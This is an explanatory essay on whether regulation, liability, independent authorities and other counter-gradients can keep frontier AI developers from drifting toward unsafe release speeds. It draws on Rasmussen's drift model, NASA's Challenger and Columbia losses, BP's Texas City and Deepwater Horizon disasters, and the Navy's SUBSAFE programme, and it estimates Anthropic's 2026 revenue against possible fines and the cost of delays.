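# What could hold frontier AI developers back from unsafe speed, and for how long

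## What is a counter-gradient, and why does it have to be constant?

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for customers, capital and staff, and a lab that tests a model for longer may reach the market after its rivals. Most have published safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing their models and for what they will do when the models reach dangerous capabilities. A lab can loosen these rules because it writes them, and following them takes time that a competitor may not be spending.

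Researchers who study industrial accidents have long asked whether anything can hold an organisation to a safe pace under such conditions. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety scientist at Risø National Laboratory, gave an influential answer in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He described organisations as subject to gradients, which are steady pressures that move everyday choices in one direction, such as toward lower cost or less effort. A counter-gradient is any pressure toward safety that opposes the gradients of cost, speed and effort. Rasmussen's example was the safety campaign, which he thought works only for as long as somebody keeps it up.

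### Three boundaries and two gradients

Rasmussen started from the fact that instructions never fully specify how to do a job. People can reach the same target in many ways, and they choose among them by workload, cost, risk of failure and even the pleasure of trying something new. Practically nobody follows rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike simply by following every rule exactly.

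The ways of working that remain open form a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first fails economically because it can no longer pay for the way it operates. If it crosses the second, the workload becomes unacceptable, and staff cannot or will not carry on. The third is the boundary of acceptable risk, past which operation is no longer safe enough. Rasmussen called it the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. An organisation's margin is the distance between its current practice and this third boundary.

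Management supplies a cost gradient that pushes practice away from economic failure, and staff discover an effort gradient that pushes it away from overload. Both push practice toward the third boundary, that of acceptable risk. Daily work also varies as people adjust to local conditions, and Rasmussen compared these variations to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas. But people have a reason to repeat shortcuts that save time or money, so under steady gradients the random movement acquires a direction. Rasmussen expected that the result would "very likely" be a systematic migration toward the boundary. If crossing it is irreversible, an accident may follow.

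Drift is the gradual loss of safety margin through many small decisions, each reasonable to the people who make it. Rasmussen read the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl and argued that the organisations had drifted toward an accident under pressure to be cost-effective. Others had seen these accidents as coincidences of independent failures and human errors. Rasmussen was interpreting disasters after the fact, though, and we can't tell from disasters alone how many organisations felt the same pressures and stayed inside the boundary.

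### Why layered defences hide the loss

Hazardous industries usually protect themselves with several independent safeguards, so that one failure alone does no harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. As a side effect, nothing visible happens when somebody lets one safeguard lapse. The person who skips a check sees nothing go wrong and concludes that the check was unnecessary. That may be true if everyone else's safeguards are intact, but the person can rarely know whether they are.

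Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He found that people who had little contact with one another had each contributed to the accident. The ship was less stable because a shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely loaded too much, and the ferry carried excess passengers. Operations managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and were pressing the crew for time. As a result, the docking procedure changed and the crew fell into unsafe habits. Each department was trying to run its own part economically, and none could see the state of all the defences at once. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, such defences "are likely to degenerate systematically through time". He also thought that without the final trigger, some other ordinary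 variation would have set off the accident later.

The same loss happens faster in hospitals. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a large American hospital where the recovery room could not accept a patient from surgery because it was full. One of its patients needed an intensive care bed, but the patient in that bed was waiting to move to an ordinary ward. The ward bed was occupied by someone who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to arrive. The hospital had been full for weeks. Its spare beds had looked like waste, but they had provided the slack that kept a late relative from delaying an operation. Without slack, a small event can move the whole organisation a long way, so a margin that was adequate before may no longer be.

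Cook and Rasmussen added that nobody knows exactly where the boundary of acceptable risk lies, and that only accidents give unambiguous information about it. Organisations therefore set their own limit somewhat inside where they believe the boundary is. Crossing that limit without harm, which they call "flirting with the margin", makes it look too cautious, and over time people move it outward. After a painful, public accident they move it back in one step, but it drifts outward again during a long quiet period.

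### What Rasmussen said about safety campaigns

Rasmussen compared three ways of keeping people away from the edge of safe operation. One is to widen the margin with better equipment, but he expected people to adapt in ways that use up the extra margin, and he cited radar and anti-lock car brakes as possible examples. If the equipment also makes loss of control more abrupt, it may leave everyone less safe.

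A second way is to instruct and motivate people. He wrote that such campaigns may create a "counter gradient" to the cost gradient and so help to maintain the margin. But the struggle for a good safety culture never ends, because "it only works as long as it acts as a continuous pressure" that compensates for the pressure of the work itself.

Rasmussen gave no rate at which a campaign's effect decays. He thought it more promising to identify the boundaries of safe operation and make them visible to the people who work near them.

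Rasmussen preferred the third way partly for economic reasons. Operating close to a known boundary may be safer and cheaper than keeping a large margin that wears away unpredictably under pressure. But the approach only works if someone can find the boundary. He thought this was feasible for tightly engineered systems such as power stations and chemical plants, where analysts can work out in advance which combinations of failures lead to disaster. For less structured work, he described it as a research problem.

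### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation shows how much depends on the pressure being continuous. The model and its numbers are purely illustrative and are not Rasmussen's.

Suppose an organisation starts with a margin of 10 units and the combined pull of cost and effort removes 1 unit a month. With nothing pushing back, the margin is gone after 10 months. Now suppose that management launches a campaign which adds 3 units a month at first, three times the strength of the pull, and that the campaign fades at a continuous rate of 20% a month. After t months it is adding 3e^(−0.2t) units a month. Summing its contributions and subtracting the pull gives the margin:

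M(t) = 10 − t + 15(1 − e^(−0.2t))

| Month | Margin with no campaign | Margin with a fading campaign | Margin with a constant push of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 13.0 | 10 |
| 14 | past the boundary | 10.1 | 10 |
| 20 | past the boundary | 4.7 | 10 |
| 25 | past the boundary | about 0 | 10 |

The margin grows for about 5.5 months, until the campaign has weakened to the strength of the pull, and peaks near 14.5 units. It falls back to its starting value of 10 after about 14 months and reaches zero at about 25. A manager who reviewed the campaign at month 12 would find a margin of 11.6, higher than at the start, and could reasonably call the campaign a success, although the margin would already be shrinking by about 0.7 units a month.

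The 15 in the formula is the campaign's opening strength divided by its rate of fading, and it is the most the campaign can contribute. Doubling the opening strength adds another 15 units and postpones the crossing to about month 40. Halving the rate of fading has almost the same effect. However strong its launch, a campaign that fades this way only delays the crossing, whereas a constant push of 1, a third of the original campaign's opening strength, holds the margin at 10 indefinitely. Relaunching the original campaign every 15 months would also work, keeping the margin between roughly 9 and 14.5, but someone would have to relaunch it reliably each time, even when things seemed to be going well.

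### Why pressure for safety tends to fade

The calculation assumes, without explaining why, that the campaign fades. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, an MIT doctoral thesis, traced the problem to time horizons. Organisations measure performance in the short term, by output, cost and delivery dates. They can observe safety only indirectly and over the long term, because its benefits are accidents that did not happen. A manager who cancels a training course can see the saving this quarter, but the added risk does not appear in the accounts. If accidents are rare, the organisation can be both more efficient and free of accidents for years.

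Pressure in the other direction comes mainly from accidents and regulators, and Marais argued that both kinds are intermittent. An organisation tries to improve just after an accident, but other goals take over as the memory fades. She thought this had happened at NASA between the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Regulatory pressure can weaken between inspections, and if inspections are infrequent, the organisation may face none for long periods.

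Success can also weaken a safety programme. Marais drew on earlier work on very safe systems, such as commercial aviation, which suggested that people lose their sense of how a system fails once incidents become rare. Money spent on safety then looks better spent elsewhere. Cook and Rasmussen similarly found that counter-gradients in hospitals are hard to create and sustain, "especially when systems appear to be operating successfully".

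Marais thought that performance and safety only seem to conflict, because in the long run a disaster hurts performance too. This is a fair point about an organisation that can expect to last that long. It has less force for a company whose managers believe it won't survive if it loses the next year to a competitor.

### How well supported the model is

Rasmussen presented his model as a diagram and an argument, with no equations. Morrison and Wears turned it into a computer simulation, which they presented at a conference in 2017 as *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* and published as a journal article in 2021. They used system dynamics, a method that represents an organisation as quantities linked by feedback loops and delays. Under pressure for better performance, the simulated organisation's standard of acceptable performance drifted, which could lead it to operate at very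 high risk of catastrophic failure. Across a variety of scenarios, the simulation reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described, and the experiments also suggested some ways to make the system safer.

That result supports the logic of the model. The mechanisms Rasmussen named are enough to produce drift when specified precisely, and some verbal theories fail when made that precise. The result cannot show how strong the gradients are in any real company, because the modellers were reproducing a pattern that safety researchers had already described.

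The model's main limitation is that it is conceptual, and researchers have rarely measured its gradients. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, noted that the diagram specifies no variables to record, no units of movement and no measurable boundaries. He tried to supply these for one narrow case, software that retries a request when the first attempt fails. A retry can rescue the request, but too many retries add load, so operators limit the share of attempts that may be retries. In two of Krasnovsky's recorded runs, that share stood at 16.7%, under a limit of 50%. A single inspection would have rated the two runs the same, even though the share had just fallen to that level in one and just risen to it in the other.

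Krasnovsky also separated two ways of losing margin. The change in margin equals the change in the limit minus the change in the retry share, so the margin can shrink because practice has moved or because the limit has. An AI lab may test each new model as carefully as the last and still lose margin, if the new model can do more harm and the boundary has therefore moved inward. Krasnovsky's method does not extend to this case. His limits were administrative settings with no established link to actual failures, and he did not measure organisational pressures. Cook and Rasmussen complained in 2005 that little or no safety work tracked where an organisation was operating or how it was moving. Frontier labs still have no accepted unit for stating their margin or how much of it they lose each month.

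### From ferries to frontier labs

The case for applying the model to AI companies rests mostly on analogy. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares the labs with organisations that drifted into disaster, among them Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Evaluations that might delay a release could hurt a lab's competitive position. When a model passes its tests and causes no incident after release, people take this as proof that the model and the tests were sound, the inference that Cook and Rasmussen warned against. The paper also describes self-certification, in which a company judges its own compliance, as the default form of governance for frontier AI. The parallels are plausible, but they do not measure how far any lab has drifted.

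*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how rivalry changes people's choices. Participants in a simple game competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's choice in the previous round and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Executives have lawyers and reputations that the players did not, so the experiment is not a guide to the size of the effect in companies. But its direction suggests that the pull is strongest on whichever company is losing. In the numerical illustration, a constant push of 1 holds the margin only while the pull stays at 1. If the pull rises to 1.5, the margin of 10 is gone in 20 months. A counter-gradient for AI labs would therefore need to be continuous and able to strengthen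 when a company falls behind.

Competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists incentives, liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. For frontier developers, the main candidates are binding regulation, liability and insurance, independent testing, whistleblower channels, boards and investors, agreements between rival labs, and buyers' requirements. They would act at different points in Rasmussen's picture. An agreement between rivals could weaken the gradient itself, since a lab has less reason to hurry if its competitors have slowed down. Liability and insurance would make haste more expensive. Independent testers and whistleblowers can show outsiders how close a lab is to the boundary, though others usually have to act on what they reveal. Regulators, directors and large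 customers can refuse permission, money or orders, but they would have to stay willing to do so through years when nothing visibly went wrong.

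## Why did safety reforms fade after Challenger and Texas City?

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA, the American space agency, reorganised its safety work, resumed shuttle flights in September 1988 and completed 87 missions without losing another crew. On the next mission, in early 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

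The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records in unusual detail how a safety reform fades, tracing fifteen years of budgets, staffing and engineering decisions as well as the Columbia accident itself. The investigators found that the conditions behind the Challenger disaster had returned. Once again, managers faced schedule pressure, safety staff were silent, and people worried too little when hardware malfunctioned.

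### The safety office that NASA created

The Rogers Commission, President Reagan's inquiry into Challenger, traced the loss to a rubber O-ring that failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights, and managers had come to accept the damage. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer warned that cold weather could affect the seals. Managers in effect asked them to prove that flying was unsafe. Nobody thought to include safety staff in the discussion.

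The Commission asked for a headquarters safety office with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, enough staff of its own, and independence from the programmes it would oversee. It also told NASA to fly only as often as its resources allowed.

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months while it redesigned the joint. It moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington, and set up the safety office in July 1986. But the new office mainly made policy and gave advice. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and got most of their funding from the programmes they were checking. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected to this in 1990 and called for central funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA had still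 not introduced it in 2003. Part of the apparent decay in NASA's safety reforms was therefore a failure to complete them.

### Fifteen years of savings

In early 1991, less than three years after the return to flight, NASA set out to cut the shuttle budget by 3 to 5% a year for five years. The plan rested on a belief that the agency had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and that its many layers of inspection had become bloated.

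The first cuts may have done little harm. The shuttle's operating costs fell 21% by 1994, and outside reviewers concluded that NASA had achieved this mainly by working more efficiently. But the cuts continued, because the shuttle was the easiest place to find money. The end of the Cold War had removed the best political argument for human space flight, so NASA's budget stayed roughly flat while the agency tried to build the International Space Station. From 1994 the White House budget office made NASA cover any overrun on the station from its human space flight budget, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. Over a decade the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole.

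In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and advised NASA to supervise it less closely. NASA's outside safety panel answered that this smacked of complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton in protest. Until then a team of contractors and a team of civil servants had checked each other's work on every shuttle, and Garcia thought NASA was about to end this double check to save money.

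NASA followed the committee's advice. In 1996 it began to transfer most shuttle operations, including many inspections, to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA's own staff moved from inspecting the work to reviewing the contractor's performance, and the agency cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. In the same year it returned control of the programme to Houston, where it had been before Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme from headquarters, argued that NASA had gone ten years without a mishap under headquarters control and had no reason to go back. He resigned when the administrator, Daniel Goldin, overruled him. Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 to 17,462, and the number of civil servants assigned to the shuttle at headquarters fell from 120 to about a dozen.

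Warnings had some effect. After two close calls on one flight in July 1999, Goldin appointed an independent team, which reported that the desire to cut costs was eroding risk management. NASA stopped the staff cuts and started hiring. It also proposed spending $1.836 billion over five years on shuttle upgrades, but within a year it had reduced the plan to $1.220 billion, mostly because operating costs had risen and the budget had not.

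The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw no straightforward answer to whether the budgets had threatened safety, and it found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk. But it concluded that by 2003 the programme was operating "too close to too many margins".

### The countdown to February 2004

The Space Station also brought back the schedule pressure that the Rogers Commission had criticised. In 2001 the station was $4 billion over its projected budget. The White House agreed to fund a reduced version and said it would consider a larger one only if NASA first showed that it could meet budgets and deadlines. Planners calculated that a shuttle could deliver the last American piece of the reduced station, a connecting module called Node 2, on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic at the time, and managers assumed they could move it if necessary.

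Technical problems then used up the spare time, but the date did not change. By the late summer of 2002 NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in less than sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Staff recovered time by working through holidays, doing tasks in parallel and reducing tests. Senior managers told the investigators there had been no undue pressure, but the workforce described a great deal of it. The investigators thought the evidence favoured the workforce.

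Every month the programme managers briefed the administrator on how many days of schedule margin remained before the launch of Node 2, typically devoting more than half of their slides to it. NASA had no comparable figure for the margin of safety, or even a programme-wide database of quantitative risks, so the administrator could see a lost day much more easily than a weakened safeguard.

### How foam strikes became acceptable

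Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, because the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Yet debris struck Columbia on the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam came off on most later flights as well.

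Each safe landing made foam damage look more ordinary. Engineers classed a problem as "in-family" if it fell within their previous experience. NASA had introduced this label after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but as a result familiar ones got less. NASA gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue that affected how soon a shuttle could fly again.

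Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp where the tank joined the shuttle. When the ramp shed foam in 1983, NASA recorded an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that the problem had to be solved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the case once technicians had repaired the tiles, without addressing why the foam had come off. In 1992 a piece measuring about 26 by 10 inches came off. One NASA office called the damage an accepted risk, and another did not consider it a safety issue.

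In October 2002 another large piece of foam broke away and gouged the insulation on a booster. For the first time, managers decided not to record a known loss from the ramp as an anomaly. They asked the tank's engineers to find the cause, but set the deadline after the next launch and then moved it past the following one, Columbia's. A launch delay would have kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and endangered the date for Node 2. The headquarters safety office, which NASA had created because of Challenger, presented an estimate of a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. Investigators later counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, a rate of about 10%.

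Foam from the ramp on the external fuel tank hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers asked them to show that the photographs were mandatory, which was hard to do without seeing the damage. Safety staff attended the meetings, unlike in 1986, but they only listened and agreed.

This closely resembles the drift that Rasmussen described. The investigators stressed that the danger was much clearer in hindsight. NASA could still stop flying when people recognised a danger, and it had grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, over problems such as faulty wiring. It kept flying despite the foam because its staff had already classified foam as harmless.

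### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, flammable liquid overflowed from a vent at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. The resulting explosion killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, found that cost-cutting by Amoco, the previous owner, and then by BP had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe". CBS News reported that BP had ordered its refineries to cut fixed spending by 25% soon after merging with Amoco. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, concern about cost had also discouraged managers from replacing the old vent drum with a flare, which would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety, and a spokesman pointed out in EHS Today's *CSB* that the company's own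 investigation had not identified funding decisions as a root cause.

BP knew of safety problems at the refinery before the explosion and had responded with reforms. But Snow reported in *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* that these reforms focused on compliance with procedures and on-the-job injuries, and ignored potentially catastrophic risks. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, explained how this could happen. BP's directors had set up the panel at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, and it studied the company's five American refineries. In a passage that Izundu quoted in a trade journal, the panel found that BP had taken its falling injury rates as a sign that it was also controlling its dangerous processes acceptably. Most workplace injuries are things like falls and cuts, which reveal little about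 whether a tower full of petrol components is about to overflow.

The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), similarly concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board found that this left less attention for rare disasters, according to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*.

After the explosion BP promised widespread improvements. In a settlement with OSHA, it paid about $21 million and agreed to correct the hazards that inspectors had found. OSHA later concluded that much of this work remained undone, and in October 2009 it proposed further penalties of $87.4 million, including $56.7 million for failing to correct hazards covered by the settlement. BP contested the findings but agreed in August 2010 to pay $50.6 million. By then BP had suffered a worse disaster. On 20 April 2010 gas from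 its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig it had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for nearly three months.

The evidence suggests that BP's reforms after Texas City never properly reached its drilling business, rather than reaching it and fading. The Baker Panel examined only refineries. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig, in part to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cause a missed day of work. BP had drawn false comfort from the same kind of figure before Texas City, and three years was a short time for its drilling managers to have learned that lesson and then forgotten it. At Texas City itself, OSHA complained that BP had not finished the repairs, which also differs from finishing them and letting them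 lapse. The case is not clear-cut, however, because BP had promised changes across the company.

Keeping a reform from fading takes steadier funding and inspection, but if the reform covers only part of a company, it has to be extended to the rest. More pressure on BP to make its refineries safer would have done little to protect the crew of a drilling rig. An AI lab could leave a similar gap if it tested models carefully before public release but paid less attention to the models its staff used internally.

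### A reform that lasted

In April 1963 the US Navy's nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to keep submarines from flooding and to help them recover if they do. The Navy restricted how deep a submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until it passed a new certification. A second nuclear submarine, *Scorpion*, was lost in 1968, but it had not yet been certified. By 2003 no certified submarine had sunk.

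The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied SUBSAFE to see what NASA lacked. Under SUBSAFE, the managers responsible for cost and schedule could relax a safety requirement only with approval from both the organisation that owned the technical requirements and another that checked compliance. The investigators judged the programme "relatively immune to budget pressures". At NASA, shuttle managers controlled the engineering and safety work as well as the budget and schedule, and could waive requirements more easily.

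The Navy also built its safety training around the *Thresher* and *Scorpion* accidents, which kept them from being forgotten. Its separate nuclear reactor programme had even taught more than 5,000 people the lessons of Challenger since 1996. The investigators said NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

Independent checking may prevent some launch failures. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre with no schedule or cost targets of its own, verifies for the US Air Force that a rocket is ready to launch. The investigators cited a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check, against 14.6% for commercial launches. Differences between the rockets or their customers may account for some of that gap.

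SUBSAFE has advantages an AI regulator would not have. It deals with one well-understood hazard, and engineers can specify which pipes, valves and welds keep the sea out. The Navy also has no competitor that could take its customers by certifying submarines faster. Still, the programme had lasted forty years when the investigators examined it, and for most of that time the Navy had maintained it without a new sinking to prompt it.

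### Simulating an independent authority

Partly because of these comparisons, the Columbia investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Only this authority could waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

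NASA set up such an authority and asked engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help assess it. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the simulation they built from nine linked models, covering factors such as the launch rate, safety staffing, the ageing of the shuttles, how successful the programme seemed to managers, and the authority's credibility. Nancy Leveson, who also served on the Baker Panel, had a long association with NASA, and the team drew on this as well as on interviews and accident reports.

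An earlier, simpler version had already produced a cycle in which complacency and budget cuts reduced safety work when the programme seemed safe, and risk then rose unnoticed until an accident. The researchers concluded that people should examine safety most carefully when a programme appears highly successful. In a more detailed version, NASA could contract out more and more work with little change in risk until it could no longer oversee its contractors, after which risk rose steeply.

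The researchers tested the authority by running the full simulation 200 times, randomly varying the settings that described it by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority remained effective for a long time. Even in those runs, it became less effective after the first success, because people began to see safety as a solved problem and managers moved resources to more urgent work. The decline eventually levelled off, and risk stayed low for decades of simulated time.

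In the remaining runs (by implication fewer than 50), the authority gained influence quickly and then collapsed because it had too little money, staff or support to make a lasting difference. As its credibility fell, so did its ability to reduce risk, and accidents became frequent. Managers responded by giving safety more resources, but the authority had by then lost too much standing to contribute much. Its overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying. The numerical illustration in the previous section assumed that a relaunched campaign recovers its full strength, but in these runs the authority did not regain its full strength after it collapsed.

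Workload could start the collapse. At first the authority's staff could investigate more incidents by working faster, but as the number rose they cut corners, their fixes became less effective, and more incidents followed. Dulac and colleagues therefore thought the number of open investigations would give an earlier warning than the number of waivers, which rose sharply only when risk was already increasing fast. They also suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees usually know which jobs carry influence. They found that the authority was not fully independent. NASA shielded the authority's senior engineers from budget and schedule pressure, but those engineers depended on colleagues who also worked for the projects under review.

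The share of failed runs depends on the 30% range and on feedback loops that the researchers chose to build in, so it is not an estimate of the chance that NASA's authority would fail. The simulation is more useful for showing that moderate differences in staffing and support can lead to very different outcomes for two authorities with the same formal powers.

### Five questions about durability

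These cases suggest five questions to ask about any force that might hold back a frontier developer. The table applies these questions to the three reforms.

| Durability question | NASA's safety office after 1986 | BP's refinery reforms after 2005 | SUBSAFE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the force act without a fresh accident or decision? | Partly. The office was permanent, but managers could accept a risk at each launch review. | Partly. OSHA returned to inspect, but BP had to choose to do much of the work. | Yes. A submarine without certification faced limits on its use. |
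| Is it funded and staffed independently of those it restrains? | No. Most safety money at the centres came from the programmes. | No, apart from OSHA's inspectors. | Mostly. Separate organisations set and checked the requirements. |
| Does it grow as the commercial pull grows? | No. Safety staff had shrunk by the time the station schedule tightened. | There is no sign that it did. | Untested. The Navy sells nothing. |
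| Does it bind rivals too? | NASA had no direct rival for shuttle flights. | The Baker Panel studied BP alone. | The Navy had no commercial rival. |
| Can it see what it is meant to restrain? | Poorly. Staff saw the foam but misjudged the danger. | Poorly before 2005, when injury rates hid the larger risk. | Yes, for flooding. |

The first question separates a standing rule, which applies by default, from a campaign, which depends on people choosing to act. Someone had to decide to delay a shuttle launch and justify the delay to colleagues who were worried about the schedule. Under SUBSAFE, the restriction applied until someone had shown that the submarine was safe. A lab's safety framework could keep a model unreleased until it passes its tests, or let it go out on schedule unless someone objects.

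The evidence here is weakest for the questions about commercial pull and rivals. The pull on NASA came from Congress and the White House, which are only rough stand-ins for investors and customers. I include the question about rivals mainly because of the economics of competition, although UPI (2007) reported Baker saying that BP's deficiencies were not unique to the company. If other refiners had the same weaknesses, reforming BP alone would have left most of the danger in place and given its competitors a cost advantage. American nuclear operators tried to solve this problem with a shared peer review body.

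The last question is probably the hardest for AI, because labs have no accepted way to measure their safety margin, as the Navy does when it inspects a weld. Even an authority with secure funding and full legal powers could track the wrong measure for years, as OSHA did with injury rates.

The five questions are based on a few cases. Investigators studied NASA and BP because their safeguards had failed, and chose SUBSAFE for comparison because it had worked. Nobody made a similar study of organisations whose reforms faded without an accident, or of programmes that shared SUBSAFE's design and failed anyway. Judging a force by these questions may therefore overestimate or underestimate how long it will last.

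## How strong is the commercial pressure at frontier labs?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to a company filing ahead of its share offering. These figures allow a rough estimate of the commercial pressure that an opposing incentive would have to match, and a comparison of that pressure with the cost of a fine or a delayed release.

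### Revenue, losses and commitments

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from 144% the quarter before. Even at the slower rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

Operating expenses grew even faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Excluding stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations, the company still made a profit. But price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth from the previous quarter by about $600 million, which may reflect competition from cheaper models.

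OpenAI was losing far more. Investors told foreign media that its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the second quarter, OpenAI spent nearly three dollars for each dollar it took in. Some shareholders were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic.

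The labs have also promised to spend money they have not yet earned. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That averages $192 million a day, slightly more than the company's daily revenue in the third quarter.

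Commitments like these make delay expensive because a lab that has reserved a data centre generally pays for it whether or not a new model is ready. If a release slips by a month, the lab has to keep paying while it waits for income from the model. Anthropic could keep more flexibility by renting capacity for short periods, but at a much higher price. Long contracts are a sensible way to save money, but they also make it somewhat harder to wait.

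The bills do not make waiting impossible, though. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it had committed to spend over the next year. When computing capacity is scarce, a lab can also use the machines it had set aside for one model to serve customers of another. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of capacity in September 2026 that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro tier.

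### Fines measured in hours of revenue

For Anthropic, third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. A $1 million penalty, a sum that appears in some AI laws, equals about eight minutes of that revenue.

Other laws cap fines at a share of the preceding year's revenue, such as 3%. A 3% fine equals about 11 days of current revenue for a company that isn't growing, five and a half days if revenue has doubled since that year, and about one day if it has grown tenfold.

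Anthropic is close to the last case. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, which AP described as growth of 13 times, so it took in roughly $2.6 billion in the same months of 2025. Its revenue for the last quarter of 2025 was probably between the previous quarter's $1.4 billion and the next quarter's roughly $4.7 billion. (The $4.7 billion follows from the $16.3 billion that *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) gives for the first half of 2026.) That puts revenue for 2025 between about $4.0 billion and $7.3 billion.

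| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take in this sum, at its third-quarter 2026 rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| 3% of 2025 revenue | $120 million to $220 million | 16 to 28 hours |
| 3% of 2026 revenue, if the fourth quarter only matches the third | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| 3% of a full year at the third-quarter rate | $2.0 billion | 11 days |

A fine imposed in 2027 would therefore be at least seven times as large in dollars as one imposed in 2026 for the same conduct. If Anthropic's revenue had doubled again by then, the company would still take in enough revenue to cover the fine in about four days. A fine set as a percentage of past revenue is a smaller percentage of a growing company's current revenue, and the gap narrows only when growth slows.

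### What a delay costs

Revenue overstates what a lab loses by delaying a single model. The lab keeps selling its existing models during the delay, and some customers who would have bought the new one will buy it later. The lab also saves the cost of running the new model in the meantime.

A rough but more realistic estimate starts from growth of 47% a quarter, or about 14% a month. If all of this growth depends on new models, which is probably too high, and holding one back for a month puts the company a month behind, its revenue is about 12% lower than it would otherwise be. At the third quarter's average of $5.7 billion a month, the company loses nearly $700 million for each month it stays behind, or $22 million a day.

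The money at stake in releasing the model is three to six times the fine based on 2025 revenue. A company that cared only about money, and expected no other consequences, would do better to release the model and pay the fine.

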